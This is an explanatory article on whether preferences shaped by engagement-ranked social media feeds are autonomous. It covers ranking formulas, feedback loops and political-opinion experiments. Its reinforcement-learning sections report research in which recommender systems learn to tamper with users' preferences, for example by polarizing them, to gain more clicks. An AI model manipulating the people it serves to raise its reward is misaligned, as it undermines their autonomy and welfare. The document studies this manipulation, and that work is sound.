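# Are preferences formed by engagement-optimized feeds autonomous?

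## What is an engagement-optimized feed, and how could a preference come from one?

An engagement-optimized feed is a personalized stream of content that a platform ranks mainly by how much engagement it expects each item to produce. Engagement means measured reactions, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all run such feeds. Experimenters usually compare them with the older chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. People's tastes, opinions and habits may change as they use a ranked feed. If they do, this raises the questions of whether the resulting preferences are still the person's own and whether platforms, researchers and governments should defer to them.

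### How the ranking works

The software behind a feed is a recommender system, an algorithm that takes a large set of items and picks the few a person will see. Platforms keep the details private, but Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together a common four-stage design from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

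Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules, mostly through automated filters and usually once for all users. Candidate generation then narrows the remaining pool, which may hold millions of items, to about 500 that could plausibly interest a particular person. Ranking scores each candidate and sorts the list. Re-ranking adjusts the order so that one author or news story does not fill the top of the screen. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that a monotonous feed can hold people in the short term but wear them out in the long term, so variety often serves engagement too.

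Most of what matters here happens at the ranking stage. Machine-learning models, trained on records of past behavior, estimate the probability that this person will like, comment on or share each candidate. They lean heavily on other people's records. As the philosopher Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, explains, the system in effect works out how similar users engaged with similar posts. A formula called the value model then combines the estimates into one score. Brown gives the simplified version from Thorburn and colleagues in full:

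$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Value} = {} & 1 \times \Pr(\text{like}) + 3 \times \Pr(\text{comment}) + 10 \times \Pr(\text{share}) + 4 \times (\text{expected dwell time}) \\
& - 6 \times \Pr(\text{fake account}) - 7 \times \Pr(\text{low-quality news}) - 10 \times \Pr(\text{clickbait})
\end{aligned}
$$

Pr stands for "probability of", and dwell time is how long the person will probably look at the item. The weights are made up for illustration. "Optimizing for engagement" refers to the terms with a plus sign. The terms with a minus sign penalize an item for what it probably is, regardless of what the viewer does with it.

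Suppose the formula has to rank two posts for one woman. One is an angry post about a parking ban in her town. The other is a clear guide to fixing a cold radiator, and if asked, she would call it the most useful thing she saw all day. The predictions below are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

| Term | Weight | Parking post: prediction | Parking post: points | Radiator guide: prediction | Radiator guide: points |
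|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Share | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0.05 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **3.10** | | **2.75** |

She is eight times as likely to like the guide, she spends half a minute on each post, and the penalties lower the parking post's score by almost a full point. The parking post still ranks first, because a quarrel draws comments and shares, which the formula weights more heavily than likes. The formula has no term for her own opinion of what was worth seeing. Other numbers could reverse the order, but the pattern also occurs in a real feed. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study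 in which X's feed treated outrage as interest.

X is also the platform whose real weights are public. In August 2026 it released the working configuration of its "For You" feed. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply or quote, and 20 for a share by copied link. The negative weights were far larger. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post. The weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people did, so one report does not cancel 468 likes, as some readers concluded. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a huge weight it would hardly affect a post's score.

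Those penalties give users some protection. Under X's August weights for likes and replies alone, the parking post would score 1.525 and the radiator guide 0.45, but a predicted chance of about 2.5% that the woman taps "not interested" would erase that lead. This protects her only if she tends to tap it. The system records her reply to the parking post even if she argues for twenty minutes and regrets it at bedtime.

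Thorburn and colleagues stress that no real platform optimizes for engagement alone. Platform employees writing in Lawfare say that ranking also draws on survey answers and on how recent a post is. The ranking weights also change. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who goes through each release of the code, a like on X had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72 by early December 2026.

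### What behavior can reveal about preference

A feed built this way learns mostly from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what a person does, rather than stated preferences, which the person reports when asked. In *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice*, Stafford illustrates the gap by comparing the music he tells people he likes with the record of what he plays. Economists have tended to trust revealed preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022) observe in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that both sources have faults. People misreport what they want and are swayed by how a question is worded, while their behavior reflects only the options they had.

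Behavior is also ambiguous. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from their actions, and Brown applies the point to a viewer who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy that sort of video and want more, or it may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may have hate-watched it, or looked away from the screen because his spouse was talking to him. The log entry is the same in every case, and the feed will probably show him more videos of the same sort.

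Several of these readings depend on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to keep scrolling. The idea comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose standard example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants to stop wanting it. Milder cases are common. Ashton and Franklin describe guilty pleasures, such as a film that someone enjoys while wishing they did not. People can also want a preference they lack. For example, one of the two dislikes mushrooms and would like to like them. Second-order desires differ from stated preferences, since someone may truthfully state that they want another hour of videos and, if asked, add that they wish they didn't.

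Ashton and Franklin complain that the word "preference" covers a lot, and at least tastes, beliefs and habits need to be distinguished. A taste is a liking for some kind of thing, and it shapes a person's preferences directly, while a belief shapes them indirectly. For example, someone who comes to think that burglary is rising in her town may start to prefer a candidate who promises more police, although she values safety as much as before. If the belief is false, her preference rests on a mistake that she would want corrected. A habit is a readiness to act in a certain way when a familiar cue appears. It can continue after the liking has gone, so it is poor evidence of what a person prefers, even though it produces many clicks.

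### Discovering, triggering and forming

A feed can bear on what someone wants in at least three ways. One is by helping them discover a preference they already had. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. By her account, the attraction was there before the recommendations drew her attention to it. People can also draw the wrong conclusion from what they are shown. Brown imagines a man who sees a lot of gay and bisexual content and infers that he behaves like gay and bisexual people, when the system may only have detected that he lives in the Castro, a San Francisco neighborhood with a large gay population.

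A feed can also trigger a passing impulse. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) describes Alice, who opens an app one evening and scrolls past many photos of friends at parties. She grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home. An advertisement then appears for a concert by a band she knows slightly and vaguely enjoys, and she buys two tickets. The system showed her the advertisement after the photos because it had learned that users like Alice click on such advertisements in that order, especially in the evening. Yet Alice may not have acquired any interest in concerts that lasts after the mood passes.

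Finally, a feed can form a lasting preference. A preference is feed-formed if a person would lack it, or hold it less strongly, had the feed not shown them what it did. Such a preference may be good or bad for them, and they may be delighted to have it.

Ashton and Franklin note that when a system keeps updating on its users' behavior, it becomes difficult to know whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed, or whether it has taught them to act in ways that raise its score. The distinction between uncovering a preference and creating one is also unclear, since psychologists have found that people construct some preferences only when a question prompts them. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who realizes she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practicing law. The question probably did some of each, and a series of well-targeted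 videos could work in the same way.

### Autonomy, deference and the problem of causes

Personal autonomy is governing one's life by one's own motives and reasons. Graff takes his version from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who describes the autonomous person as "(part) author of his own life", only part because nobody fully determines how their life goes. On this view, autonomy comes in degrees and belongs primarily to a life; a single preference or decision is autonomous insofar as it contributes to an autonomous life. Going to one concert on impulse hardly affects Alice's autonomy, but choosing how to spend her evenings that way for years would. Philosophers disagree about whether a preference is autonomous because it fits a person's present attitudes or because it has the right kind of history.

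Deference means treating a person's preference as settling, or counting towards, what should be done for or to them. A platform defers when it gives someone more of what they watched, and a government defers when it leaves a feed alone because people evidently like it. Much of the case for recommender systems rests on deference. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) reject the usual argument that these systems benefit users by estimating what they prefer and supplying it. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) give a difficult case for deference, in which a platform can infer that someone has an eating disorder and research indicates that dieting videos harm such people. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, override that person's expressed wish to see those videos.

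An outside cause is not enough to show that a feed-formed preference lacks autonomy or doesn't deserve deference. Every preference has causes, and most of them lie outside the person. Parents, friends, teachers and guidebooks steer people toward careers, partners and restaurants, and Brown's phrase "recommended selves" covers all of this, not only algorithms. If an outside cause disqualified a preference, nobody would have any of their own. But the way a preference was formed can still matter. Graff describes a wife whose upbringing taught her to put her husband's interests before her own, and who does so willingly. Her desires may fit together perfectly, and many philosophers would still hesitate to call them autonomous.

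We still need to find what, if anything, distinguishes a feed's influence from ordinary influence. Graff considers an objection from the philosophers Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen that accidental features of our surroundings push us off a rational course all the time, with or without social media. He replies that autonomy is a matter of degree, and that feeds target individual weaknesses in a way that everyday dealings do not. He adds that exposing people to such a risk is wrong even if nobody can prove damage in a given case, as with asbestos. His reply is reasonable, but it depends on the empirical claim that feeds are more hazardous than the rest of life, and he offers his examples as illustrations, not proof.

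Three invented people show how differently the question can fall.

Ruth is a nurse who had never thought about ceramics until her feed showed her a video of someone making a bowl on a potter's wheel. She watched to the end, and the feed showed her more. A year later she takes an evening class, owns a wheel and spends most Sundays at it. She knows that she would almost certainly have no interest in pottery without the feed, and she is glad she saw the video.

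Daniel used to base his vote on schools and taxes. He followed a local news account, then several accounts that the feed suggested alongside it, and over some months immigration became the issue that decides his vote. He regards his new priorities as entirely his own and can give reasons for the change. Some rest on facts he has checked, and others on posts he half remembers. He has little idea why the feed suggested those accounts.

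Ines opens a video feed in bed every night, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and usually stops after midnight. She laughs at many of the videos. She also wishes she did not want to watch them, and says she would rather read or sleep. The platform's record of her viewing looks like that of a highly satisfied user.

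## How could a feed change what its users want?

An engagement-optimized feed runs in a loop. The feed shows an item, the person watches it or scrolls past, and the platform records the reaction. The ranking models update on this record, which changes the items that come next. If seeing the item has changed the person slightly, she will react differently to those next items, and the models will update on her changed reactions.

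Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, break the feedback loop between a feed and its users into three links. Engagement affects what the feed shows, what the feed shows affects what people think, and what people think affects what they engage with. The platform's software sets only the first link, while the other two depend on psychology and everything else in people's lives. Researchers have found some evidence for each link. Bots that watch partisan or weight-loss videos get more of them, political advertisements and cable news shift opinions slightly, and people engage somewhat more with material they agree with. But these studies measured different things, and as of 2023 Stray and colleagues knew of none that had traced the whole loop in real users of a recommender system. They expect any such loop to level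 off because people have limited time and hear from friends and family, and platforms deliberately vary what they show.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman divides her interest between two topics, A and B. Her interest in A is 0.55 and her interest in B is 0.45, and these are also the chances that she clicks on an item about each. Each item she sees about A moves her interest in A 5% of the way towards 1, and each item she sees about B moves it 5% of the way towards 0. The numbers are invented.

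If the feed shows her only A, her interest after the first item is 0.55 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.5725. After *n* items it is

$$
1 - 0.45 \times 0.95^{n}
$$

which comes to about 0.73 after ten. If the feed shows an even mix of A and B instead, her interest in A falls slightly, to about 0.53 on average.

A feed that ranked by predicted clicks would choose A every time, since 0.55 is more than 0.45. If the feed instead showed A with a probability equal to her current interest in it, average interest across many women like her would stay at 0.55, because the upward and downward moves would cancel out. An experiment that compared averages would therefore find no effect. Yet each woman's interests would drift, and in the long run about 55% of the women would care almost only about A and 45% almost only about B.

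The engagement record alone can't show whether the A-only feed found a taste or created one. Over ten items, this woman would click about 6.4 times. Another woman, whose interest in A had been 0.73 all along, would click about 7.3 times, and nobody could tell the two apart from ten reactions. With millions of users, the platform could see click rates rise over time, but they would also rise if the models were getting better at picking items about A. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a related formal proof that an observer can't infer both what someone prefers and how rationally she pursues it from her behavior without adding assumptions. To tell a discovered taste from a new one, researchers have to vary the feed itself, as a field experiment on X did by assigning people to either the ranked or the chronological feed.

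### Models in which interest runs away

In the example, interest can never pass 1. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) asked when interest would grow without limit, which they call degeneracy. Their simulated user has a level of interest in each item, and a higher level makes a click more likely. A click shifts that interest by a small amount, and ignoring the item shifts it equally far in the opposite direction. They proved that if the system keeps showing the item, interest will reach arbitrarily extreme values under very mild conditions. Roughly, interest above some level must always have a chance of rising further, and interest below that level must always have a chance of falling further.

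They then simulated five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Interest ran to extremes fastest under the recommender that always chose the items whose appeal reinforced itself most strongly. That recommender also maximized clicks in the long run. The process was slower under recommenders that sometimes tried less certain items, and slowest under random selection, but it never stopped. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that depends on the user's own psychology. This conclusion follows from how they modeled the user, whose interests reinforce themselves however the items are chosen. As a remedy, they propose continually adding new items, so that the system never has to show any one of them indefinitely.

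In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?* (2021), Facebook researchers Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues got a similar result from a different model. They assumed that people drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from those that don't. In this model, even a mild drift continues unless something outside the loop intervenes, so someone who slightly prefers one category can be shown more and more of it. This effect, which they call preference amplification, was stronger when the system stuck closely to its top-scoring items.

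They also ran a test on a real video recommender, ranking borderline nudity lower for people who had consistently seen a lot of it. Overall engagement rose by 2%. If those viewers had come to want mainly such videos, engagement would probably have fallen. Perhaps the recommender had been giving their clicks too much weight, although the researchers did not report measuring anyone's preferences.

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) presents a more recent model, in which the algorithm treats each person's tastes as fixed even though its recommendations influence them. It sometimes learns people's preferences correctly despite this assumption. But the more it sticks to items that have already done well instead of trying others, the more it can polarize users. Any change it causes is a side effect, because its design doesn't account for influence.

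In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), each person's next opinion is a weighted mix of her initial opinion, the opinions of people around her and, if she clicked, the recommended item. An initial opinion that keeps its weight limits how far the feed can move anyone. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models repeated retraining and also lets people choose items they already know about, without a recommendation. Outside influences like these could keep a real feedback loop from escalating, so a model that omits them will tend to exaggerate the feed's power.

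### Why long-term training adds an incentive

A feed that ranks for immediate engagement picks whatever the person is most likely to react to now. It can change her along the way, but its training gives no credit for the change. Reinforcement learning can give such credit. This method trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole sequence of actions. For a feed, the actions are recommendations and the reward might be clicks. The system maximizes the expected value of

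$$
r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots
$$

where *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step *t*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the next reaction matters. The closer γ is to 1, the more a recommendation can earn through its effect on later reactions.

If each item about B in the worked example moved the woman 20% of the way towards B instead of 5%, ranking for immediate clicks would still pick A every time and collect about 6.4 clicks over ten items. Showing B every time would start out worse but be ahead by the fourth item, and it would collect about 7.5 clicks. Training for total clicks would therefore favor B, the topic she cares about less, because she is easier to win over to it. This could happen without anyone intending it and without the system having any concept of a preference, given enough data to detect that starting with B leads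 to more clicks.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known version of this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes that algorithms trained to maximize clicks will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour", and that this may be contributing to polarization and extremism. Making a user more predictable can make her more likely to click. Suppose her interest is divided between topics A and B, and the feed can show her either one. If it shows the topic she prefers, the probability of a click equals her interest in that topic. This probability is lowest when she is evenly split, and it rises as she moves towards either extreme. Predictability is not enough by itself, since someone who reliably ignores everything is easy to predict but never clicks.

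The incentive Russell describes is real, but it doesn't guarantee that content-selection algorithms will change what users want, as he says they will. The training has to count rewards far enough ahead, what people see has to be able to change their preferences, and the resulting gain has to be large enough to detect among all the other reasons people click. Finding better items for people's existing tastes may increase the reward much more. A feed can also make someone's next clicks easier to predict without changing what she wants, for example by introducing her to a long video series.

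*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that short-sighted training does not reliably prevent a system from changing its users. A system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better, but also by altering users' interests or driving away the people who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when training doesn't lead the system to act on it, and they found that a change in the training method can make the system start acting on it. In one simulation, they trained several recommenders in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further, even though the measure of performance stayed the same.

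### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering precisely. A recommendation can raise later engagement by changing a person's opinions, and therefore how she reacts. User tampering is learnable if a system can gain reward this way. The system exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. Tampering can be learnable without the system exploiting it.

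To see whether a system would exploit it, they simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Based on earlier social media research, they assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%.

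The trained system developed a three-phase strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session estimating which way a user leaned, the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the second half showing articles from the user's own side. It did the same with users it had not been trained on. With a centrist, whom it could not polarize, it showed articles that matched her existing taste. However, a simple rule that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the most successful one earned similar rewards. Its random choices would have polarized some users by accident, but deliberate tampering evidently added little reward in this setting.

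An operator could also directly reward a recommender system for influencing its users. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained simulated systems to move users' political beliefs further apart or closer together. He says his thesis does not prove that anyone does this now, or even that current methods could do it to real people.

### Predicting and penalizing shifts

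In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues developed a method meant to let designers predict a feed's effect on preferences before releasing it. They tested the method on simulated users because they could check it against true preferences only in simulation.

Each simulated user's preferences and each item of content are directions on a circle. The closer the two directions, the more the item engages the user. The user picks one item from each list of recommendations, partly at random but with better matches more likely. Her preferences then change according to an economic theory on which people partly choose their preferences. She shifts towards tastes that she expects future recommendations to satisfy, though her current tastes limit the shift. For example, someone whose feed is full of football might come to like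 football because liking it makes the feed more enjoyable.

All users started with preferences near 130 degrees. The researchers made choices less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so a feed could earn more engagement from users whose preferences lay there. They built in this reward for changing users' preferences to test whether the systems would find it.

A feed trained with reinforcement learning drove users' preferences far from where they had started and bunched them in one small region. A feed trained for immediate engagement pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Preferences stayed more spread out under a feed that chose at random, and they drifted in the opposite direction.

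To flag unwanted shifts, Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users chose by three sets of preferences: those users had at that moment, those they had started with, and those they would have developed under the random feed. The random feed stands in for how people would change without a recommender, which is a debatable baseline. The researchers treated a shift as suspect when the items scored well by users' current preferences but badly by the other two sets. For the penalized versions, they trained the system on all three scores with equal weight, so that it lost reward for moving users away from both of those other sets.

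| Average total score | Immediate, no penalty | Long-term, no penalty | Immediate, with penalty | Long-term, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-term training raised engagement by 31% over immediate training, but users with their original preferences would have given the chosen items a slightly negative value. The penalty made that value positive. It also cut the long-term system's engagement by about 30%, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but a platform might not. The penalized systems' higher sum is less impressive than it looks, because they were trained on that sum.

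A real platform can't read its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also tested the method without access to them. They trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, using only the lists that users saw and the items they picked. They then used the network in place of users during training. Measured against the true preferences, the resulting long-term system scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The network overestimated the scores of the unpenalized systems but still ranked them below the penalized ones.

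The method requires an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. It still worked in the simulation when the rule was somewhat wrong, but the rule may fail entirely for a viewer who hate-watches or who looks away while the video runs. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways.

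### What the simulations take for granted

These simulations show that if exposure changes preferences in a way that raises later engagement, a feed trained for long-term engagement can learn to exploit that effect. The researchers assumed how exposure changes preferences and did not test it on real people. Their assumptions also differ. In Bhagat and colleagues' model, users drift towards what they see. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's, they move away from opposing views, and in Carroll and colleagues', they adapt to what they expect to get. A strategy that works on the users in one model could therefore fail on those in another.

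The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. If each item in the worked example moved the woman's interest 0.05% of the way instead of 5%, ten items about A would raise it from 0.55 to 0.552, and reaching 0.73 would take about a thousand items. Most simulated users also lack second-order desires. But Ines, who wishes she did not want to watch videos after midnight, might notice the change in herself and delete the app.

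### How far ahead deployed feeds look

Platforms use reinforcement learning, but the published systems optimize for rewards over hours or days. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one YouTube recommender counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours, and its components changed watch time by less than 1% in live tests. With a horizon of that length, a recommender can be rewarded for showing a video that keeps someone watching all evening, but not directly for cultivating a taste that takes months to develop.

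A feed described as using "reinforcement learning" may not be trained to maximize long-term reward. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) point out that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, instead use it to match the scores of an existing ranking model. They add that engineers typically train candidate-selection models to predict only the next item. Their own method is aimed at reward over a whole listening session, but they tested it only on recorded music data. X's published weights likewise apply to predicted reactions to a single post.

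In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Pinterest explain why it is difficult to optimize for longer horizons. Signals that someone has come back are rare, arrive late and are hard to credit to any particular recommendation. So the engineers looked for behavior within a session that predicts returning. They studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, and asked what preceded a jump to at least three days a week for the next two. Saving posts and following chains of related posts, which the engineers call a "rabbit hole", were among the best predictors, while skimming many topics was a poor sign. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for the deeper behavior in its home feed, search and notifications, and Wang and colleagues report gains in engagement and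 retention.

Other platforms are moving the same way. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes an earlier Pinterest test in which engineers trained ranking on whether people returned to saved posts within seven days. Over two months, with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on revisited posts rose by roughly 1%. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users, tested a system that scores whole lists of videos by how sessions go. *SWIM* (2026) reports that time in the app rose by 0.35% and a seven-day measure of retention by 0.05%. *SaFRO* (2026), which covers Kuaishou's search, had to simulate whether users would return the next day, because recorded data can't show how a new system would affect long-term retention.

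Long-term incentives can affect these systems through testing, even though none of them plans over months. Platforms keep the versions of a feed that do well in tests lasting weeks, much as Krueger and colleagues kept their best-performing recommenders. A ranking model that optimizes only for the next click could then come to favor items that change people, if the versions that did so retained more users. This pressure is probably weak, since engineers compare only a few versions at a time and often look for gains of a fraction of a percent.

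## Do feeds change political opinions?

The best evidence that feeds change real people, not only simulated users, comes from experiments on political opinions. The results depend heavily on which part of the feed the researchers changed.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used that choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, working through the polling firm YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

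Before the study, 76% of these people used the ranked feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 chronological users, the researchers measured the effect of turning the algorithm on by comparing those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. They measured the effect of turning it off by making the equivalent comparison among the 3,759 users of the ranked feed.

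The table shows the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations moves someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Affective polarization is the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and towards the other one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
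| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching the ranked feed on are statistically significant at the 5% level, except the zero in the last row, while none of the effects of switching it off are. About 25% of the chronological users who moved to the ranked feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who did not move. Those who moved were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively.

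For all attitudes combined, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be trivial or quite large. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely moving, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that party loyalty stayed the same because political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues, which may shift within weeks.

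### Why the effect may outlast the algorithm

A browser extension saved the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological one and about 3% more liberal posts. It had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations.

The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. Among chronological users who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. The researchers found no such change for liberal accounts. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in the chronological feed. After seven weeks, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed. People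 who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the accounts they already followed.

When people follow accounts the algorithm suggests, they keep seeing posts from those accounts after the algorithm is switched off. Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain why switching it on had an effect and switching it off did not. Daniel, the invented voter who came to care most about immigration, would still see posts from every suggested account he had followed if he changed to a chronological feed.

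The explanation is plausible but only partly tested. The researchers randomized which feed people saw but not which accounts they followed, and they never turned the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people. Only about 4 more people in every 100 came to follow a conservative account, fewer than the 5 to 7 in 100 who changed their answers about Trump and Zelensky, so the posts that X inserted during those seven weeks probably persuaded some people directly.

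The two groups may also have reacted differently because they were different people. Those on the chronological feed had chosen to leave the default. They were slightly older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting the data to even out these differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that the groups may also differ in traits they did not measure, such as autonomy and a desire for control. The effect of switching on the ranked feed was therefore measured in an unusual quarter of users and could be larger or smaller in the rest. Twitter introduced the ranked feed in 2016, so many of these users had probably used it before, and the experiment did not measure the effect of first encountering it.

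### What turning a feed off can reveal

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence suggested that ranking had no political effect. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less incivility. Yet the researchers detected no change in their polarization or political attitudes.

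In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) questioned the ranked feed used as the comparison, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, though they had warned that a different ranking system might give different results. They had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% around the same time. The emergency changes may therefore explain a good part of the difference between the feeds, although the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the periods only partly overlap. Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed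 with an unusually cautious version of the ranked one, so their result is a poor guide to the effects of Facebook's feed in an ordinary month.

Even if Meta had changed nothing, the experiment could not have ruled out that the feed had already shaped users' opinions. Suppose that over several years a ranked feed has moved its users from 50 to 55 on a 100-point scale of opinion, and that such opinions do not drift back within three months. Researchers then move half of these users to a chronological feed. Three months later both halves are still at 55, so the measured effect is zero. It would also be zero if everyone had been at 55 before joining. The experiment can't distinguish these two histories because it measures only the effect of switching feeds.

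An opinion can survive a change of feed because people still follow the same accounts, remember the arguments that convinced them, and talk to friends whose feeds are still ranked. A null result is therefore compatible with earlier influence, but it is not evidence of it, since a feed that had never influenced anyone would produce the same result.

Detecting past influence requires other designs. One turns the algorithm on, and another removes both the algorithm and the followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues note that people who deactivated Facebook in a 2018 experiment became less polarized, which fits the idea that followed accounts account for much of the influence. Deactivation in 2020 seemed to reduce net votes for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

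### Changing which posts rank highly

Swapping one whole feed for another changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed only how many hostile political posts people saw. A browser extension rearranged the ranked X feeds of 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024. A political post counted as hostile if a language model found that it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence.

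After three days of ordinary use, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some people's feeds for a week. For others, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Everyone then rated the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who had seen fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their own control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did.

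Both results are only just statistically significant, with confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17, but opposite effects of similar size are less likely to be a fluke. Surveys inside the feed also showed changes in anger and sadness, but the survey after the experiment showed no detectable change. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalizing from the most heated phase of an election and from people whose feeds were already full of politics.

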